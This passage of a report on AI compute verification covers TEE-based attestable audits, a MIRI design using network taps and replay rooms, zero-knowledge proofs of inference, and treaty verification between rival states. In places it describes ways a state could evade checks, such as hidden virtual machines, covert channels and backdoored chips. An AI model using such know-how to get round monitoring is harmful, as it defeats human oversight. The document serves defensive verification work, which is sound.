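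Rene Kolga of Google, who co-wrote the Confidential Computing Consortium's clean-room blueprint, also co-wrote the technical report.

The procedure has no step that connects the tested model to the one Google serves to customers. B would need that connection in June.

### Linking the test to the model in use

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does connect them. It works in three stages, the first of which is optional:

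1. A TEE quantizes the model and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. A TEE runs the audit and publishes the score in a public log, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. The serving TEE fetches those records and refuses to load weights with a different hash. It then signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the audit score.

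A user who received a dangerous answer could take it to a regulator with evidence of which audited model had produced it.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same model running on ordinary machines.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
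|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, Nvidia L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction puts the cost of inference in the enclave at 2.2 times that of CPU inference. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU.

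Most of that penalty came from running a language model on a CPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, though it needed a larger and more expensive machine. At 1.84 tokens per second, a test that produced a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that runs on GPUs with TEEs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

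Nitro has its own type of attestation document, and anyone who relies on it must trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several companies' TEEs, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. That would make it harder to get a false result accepted, but it would also give attackers more chances to steal the weights or the questions, because breaking any one of the TEEs would be enough. Each additional TEE would benefit B at a risk borne mostly by A.

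### What companies already run

Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a particular set of weights. The company has since begun signing all of its internal token traffic, and found one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch" through the signatures. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification", because it thinks several methods could give high assurance and the old name suggested only one.

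A company that checks its own traffic needs no shared format. If Anthropic showed the signatures to B, B could conclude only that Anthropic vouched for the outputs, unless B also had evidence of where the signing key was and what software could use it. A separate Anthropic design for confidential inference uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to provide such evidence.

Consumer services have taken attestation furthest in practice. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil in which the user's software checks a server's attestation before sending any data to the server. An auditor could make almost the same check. Apple launched its service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 with server chips and an attestation scheme that it designed itself. Its customers therefore rely on Apple for the chip, the software and the list of approved versions.

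Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, admits a server only after checking it against "internal reference values", according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including Google's Oak library for attested connections.

| System | Source of the attestation format | Who decides which software is acceptable |
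|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's double-blind test | The IETF, with a profile by Google | Google and Nvidia, then each party |
| Attestable Audits | Amazon | Anyone who rebuilds the published software |
| Anthropic's signed traffic | Signatures for internal use | Anthropic |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple, which publishes its software versions |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | Google |

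A regime can still learn from what goes wrong in these services. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it emphasised settings that the measurements left out, such as feature flags and environment variables. An operator could use these settings to change the program's behaviour without changing the hash.

### Treaty designs that use attestation as one layer

Two treaty designs published in July 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and the other by Harack and colleagues, both combine attestation with other verification methods. Baker and colleagues use six largely independent approaches, so a cheating state would have to get past all six. The first is security features built into AI chips, which include attestation. Two others use monitoring devices separate from the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

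One group of researchers judges much of this technology unready, because engineers have not yet built it or tested it under serious attack. In the group's design, even attestation that a state could hack is useful, because a forged report would have to match what the other layers of verification recorded.

Using deliberately conservative assumptions about technology, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware plus fairly simple added devices. Other agreements would need more investment or more intrusive access. On this view, many agreements would not require fast zero-knowledge proofs or a chip that both sides trust. They want pilots to begin immediately because installing the equipment could take years.

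Neither design depends on a particular specification from the IETF, the consortium or ZKProof, although Harack and colleagues call for shared standards. Either design could use the IETF's formats to carry reports from chips.

### A design with no mutually trusted chips

Cankaya makes harsher assumptions in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. The draft assumes that A's government and companies cooperate to cheat, that B's government and companies cooperate to steal A's secrets, and that both sides have the best hackers in the world.

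The design avoids attestation by A's own hardware because that would make the whole system depend on a single chain of trust. Rival states are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor can resist foreign governments or its own, and they cannot examine its chips well enough to rule out sabotage. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a back door by changing only the trace impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

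Designing a new chip that both states trust would take years and might still fail. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore requires both states to trust only parts with no computing logic, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

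#### From a network cable to a verdict

Suppose a user in state A sends a question to the model in June.

1. The question enters a group of a few hundred AI chips through a network cable. A device called a tap, which B trusts, copies everything that passes and hashes it in blocks without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends out only the hashes. A splitter gives A the same signal, so A can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.
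3. A's equipment converts the light to electricity and back to remove any message hidden in its timing or colour. Another splitter lets B's device check that A forwarded the hashes correctly.
4. A stores the original traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, along with a list of which hashes belong to which work.
5. B later picks some hashes at random. A loads the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party.
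6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the model again, and compares the answers. It also checks that the model is on the approved list.
7. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree.

B never receives the traffic, even in encrypted form. The result may consist of nothing more than the hashes that B chose.

For the sixth step, the clusters have to reproduce A's answers exactly, which is difficult because chips round numbers differently. Cankaya asks A to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how A divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this kind of replay with a model of 4 billion weights, but the software still needs to become much faster.

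If B has no fast AI chips that it trusts, a small trusted device can send the inputs to an untrusted fast machine and withhold the answer that A claimed. A sabotaged machine could not simply return A's answer, because it would not have received it.

#### Why random checks may be enough

A wants to cheat without being caught, so it has to succeed every time, while B needs to catch it only once. If a fraction *p* of A's work breaks the rules and B checks *n* random samples, then:

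chance of catching A = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, B has a 95% chance of catching violations that make up 1% of the work. B needs 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching violations that make up 0.1%. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

However, even a small percentage of requests can be a large number. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests. Random checks would quickly expose A if it had replaced the approved model throughout a site, but they would probably miss a few thousand forbidden requests by an intelligence agency.

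A tap also covers a gap in attestation. Gloria Z notes that a machine can attest one compliant virtual machine while its operator starts a second one that the first cannot detect. If A diverted 1% of 10,000 GPUs this way, and each performed 10^15 operations per second, the diverted GPUs would perform 10^24 operations in about 116 days. The tap records traffic from both virtual machines because it is on the cable they share.

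A could still try to run hidden work that sends little over that cable. As an optional defence, B could have the machines fill their memory with random data, leaving no room for a secret model, and then demand random pieces of that data within a deadline. Filling the fast memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, so B could not do it often.

#### What could go wrong

Nobody has built the complete system. It needs a tap with hard-wired logic that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and the most advanced device of this kind so far was a reprogrammed commercial switch. Training a model is harder to monitor than using it to answer questions, because the chips exchange far more data during training. Either the taps would have to handle that volume, or the monitored area would have to enclose the entire training cluster.

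A might also bypass the taps by sending signals through the air or the power lines. The isolated room creates a risk for A too, because it puts computers controlled by B next to A's weights. B's computer could leak information one bit at a time by giving wrong answers on purpose, since each disagreement between clusters is a signal. The states would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating.

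The design therefore still depends on guards and inspectors to watch the cables, the taps and the isolated room. Cankaya expects a system to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

#### Standard parts it could still use

The design's taps need an agreed format for their hashes, which could be the Entity Attestation Token or the simpler measured-component record in RFC 10013. The clusters could read their list of approved models from a CoRIM file once the IETF finishes that format. B could use ordinary attestation to check its own cluster, since B already trusts the hardware in it.

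A treaty profile would have to remove most of the flexibility from these formats, because any optional field could hide a message. Cankaya leaves even timestamps out of the tap's output, since their last digits could carry information. Signatures could also carry hidden information. A can recompute a hash but not a signature made with B's private key, and many common methods allow several valid signatures for the same message, so the states should choose a method that allows only one.

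### Can either technology handle a frontier model?

The MIRI design would not need its isolated room if A could prove its answers mathematically, so Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B". Participants in the May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development considered these proofs and confidential computing, and found neither yet practical for the largest models.

#### Confidential computing

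*AViD Workshop 2026* describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. DeepMind's test fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google's private analytics system is smaller still, running a model with 4 billion weights on CPUs alone. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, describe models with more than 20 billion weights as a significant challenge.

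Newer hardware raises the limit. According to Nvidia, its HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across as many as eight GPUs and encrypt the NVLink connections between them. This encryption removes one obstacle for the result format by Kostal and colleagues, which assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over such links. Eight B300 GPUs have a little over two terabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A larger model would need several servers, and Trask and colleagues list encrypted multi-server clusters as future work.

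#### The cost of a proof

Generating proofs is quickly becoming more efficient. At the workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois presented work on closing the efficiency gap between running a model and proving the result. The organisers consider real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. The table gives figures that Cankaya and noze collected.

| Proof system | Model | Hardware | Reported performance |
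|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million weights | 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory | About an hour for one run |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One Nvidia A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Xie and colleagues' system | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One processor core | 150 seconds per token |
| Attestable's system | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One Nvidia H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second |

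The hardware and models differ too much to calculate a trend from these numbers. But zkLLM's result is equivalent to about 2.6 tokens per second, so Attestable's system is about 20 times faster with a model more than twice as large.

The start-up Attestable published figures for its proof system in August 2026. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, and a CPU can check one in less than a second. The system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of what Gemma can accept. It also rounds the numbers in the model's main multiplications to 8-bit integers, so B would again need a March test of the rounded model.

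A more serious problem for a treaty is that Attestable has not named its proof system or published the settings that determine its security, so B's experts could not check whether A might forge a proof. A public specification would fix that, but nobody has written a standard for proofs about neural networks.

The time needed to prove a model's computation also depends heavily on the model's dimensions. In an attention step, a model relates words to each other. NanoZK, a system from 2026, took 0.9 seconds to prove one such step at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at a width of 256. Large language models have widths in the thousands.

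#### Proving only a sample

A only has to prove its answers to a random sample of requests. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example's 200,000, could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof passed, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules.

That still leaves room for about 4.8 million forbidden requests a day. The calculation assumes a model with 13 billion weights. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya assumes that each proof would take ten times as much compute, because the compute zkLLM needed grew more slowly than model size in its tests. No one has measured this at frontier scale. The bound covers only the traffic the taps recorded, so B would need the taps and guards even if proofs took no compute.

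Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Argentina offer CommitLLM, an alternative that needs less computation. The provider runs the model on its usual GPUs, commits to what it did, and answers audits afterwards. The protocol is for models with published weights, so it would need changes before A could use it for a model whose weights are secret.

### An auditor, a regulator and a rival state

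An attestation can be good enough for an auditor but inadequate for a rival state, because they have different remedies if it turns out false.

| Who checks | What they can do about a false report | Whose hardware they can accept | Most useful parts of the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's auditor | Sue, or refuse to endorse the model | Ordinary commercial TEEs | Finished token formats and guidance on measuring applications |
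| A regulator | Demand records, inspect and impose fines | Commercial TEEs, with more checks where the stakes are high | Common formats for results and reference values, plus public logs |
| A rival state | Investigate, protest or leave the agreement | Only its own, or parts simple enough to inspect | Formats for hashes, specifications of proofs, and test vectors |

A company and its auditor can use much of this work today, because neither expects Intel or Nvidia to forge evidence for the other's benefit, and a contract covers what the technology does not. They would gain most from a shared profile for evaluations that lists the hashes and settings every report must contain, so that lawyers and engineers have less to negotiate each time. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually need as little attention from users as the lock symbol in a web browser.

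A regulator has to compare many companies that use different chips, and keep checking them for as long as they serve a model. For this it needs the IETF's common formats for attestation results and reference values, which are unfinished. The three stages of Attestable Audits fit the task well because the public log would let anyone check that a company was serving the audited model. A regulator can also question staff and seize records, so it does not have to detect every false report by technical means. A country with no authority over the chip maker or the cloud company has less of this advantage.

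The United States has begun research on AI evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay secret. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed to study them with OpenMined. NIST intends the results to inform voluntary standards, so the work could produce the shared profile that auditors lack.

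Two rival states have no court that can order a search of A's data centre. They can reuse message formats, published proof designs and collections of faulty proofs, because each side can check these itself. They cannot adopt the vendors' root keys and verdicts in the same way. Attestation may still be worth adding as an extra layer, particularly if inspectors have recorded the chips' keys, but B should not accept a valid attestation as grounds for ignoring a mismatch at the taps.

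States A and B could rehearse verification before they risk any secrets. In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested an early version of double-blind evaluation with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. A and B could run a similar exercise with a tap, two Verifiers and a deliberately swapped model to see whether both sides' equipment detects the swap.
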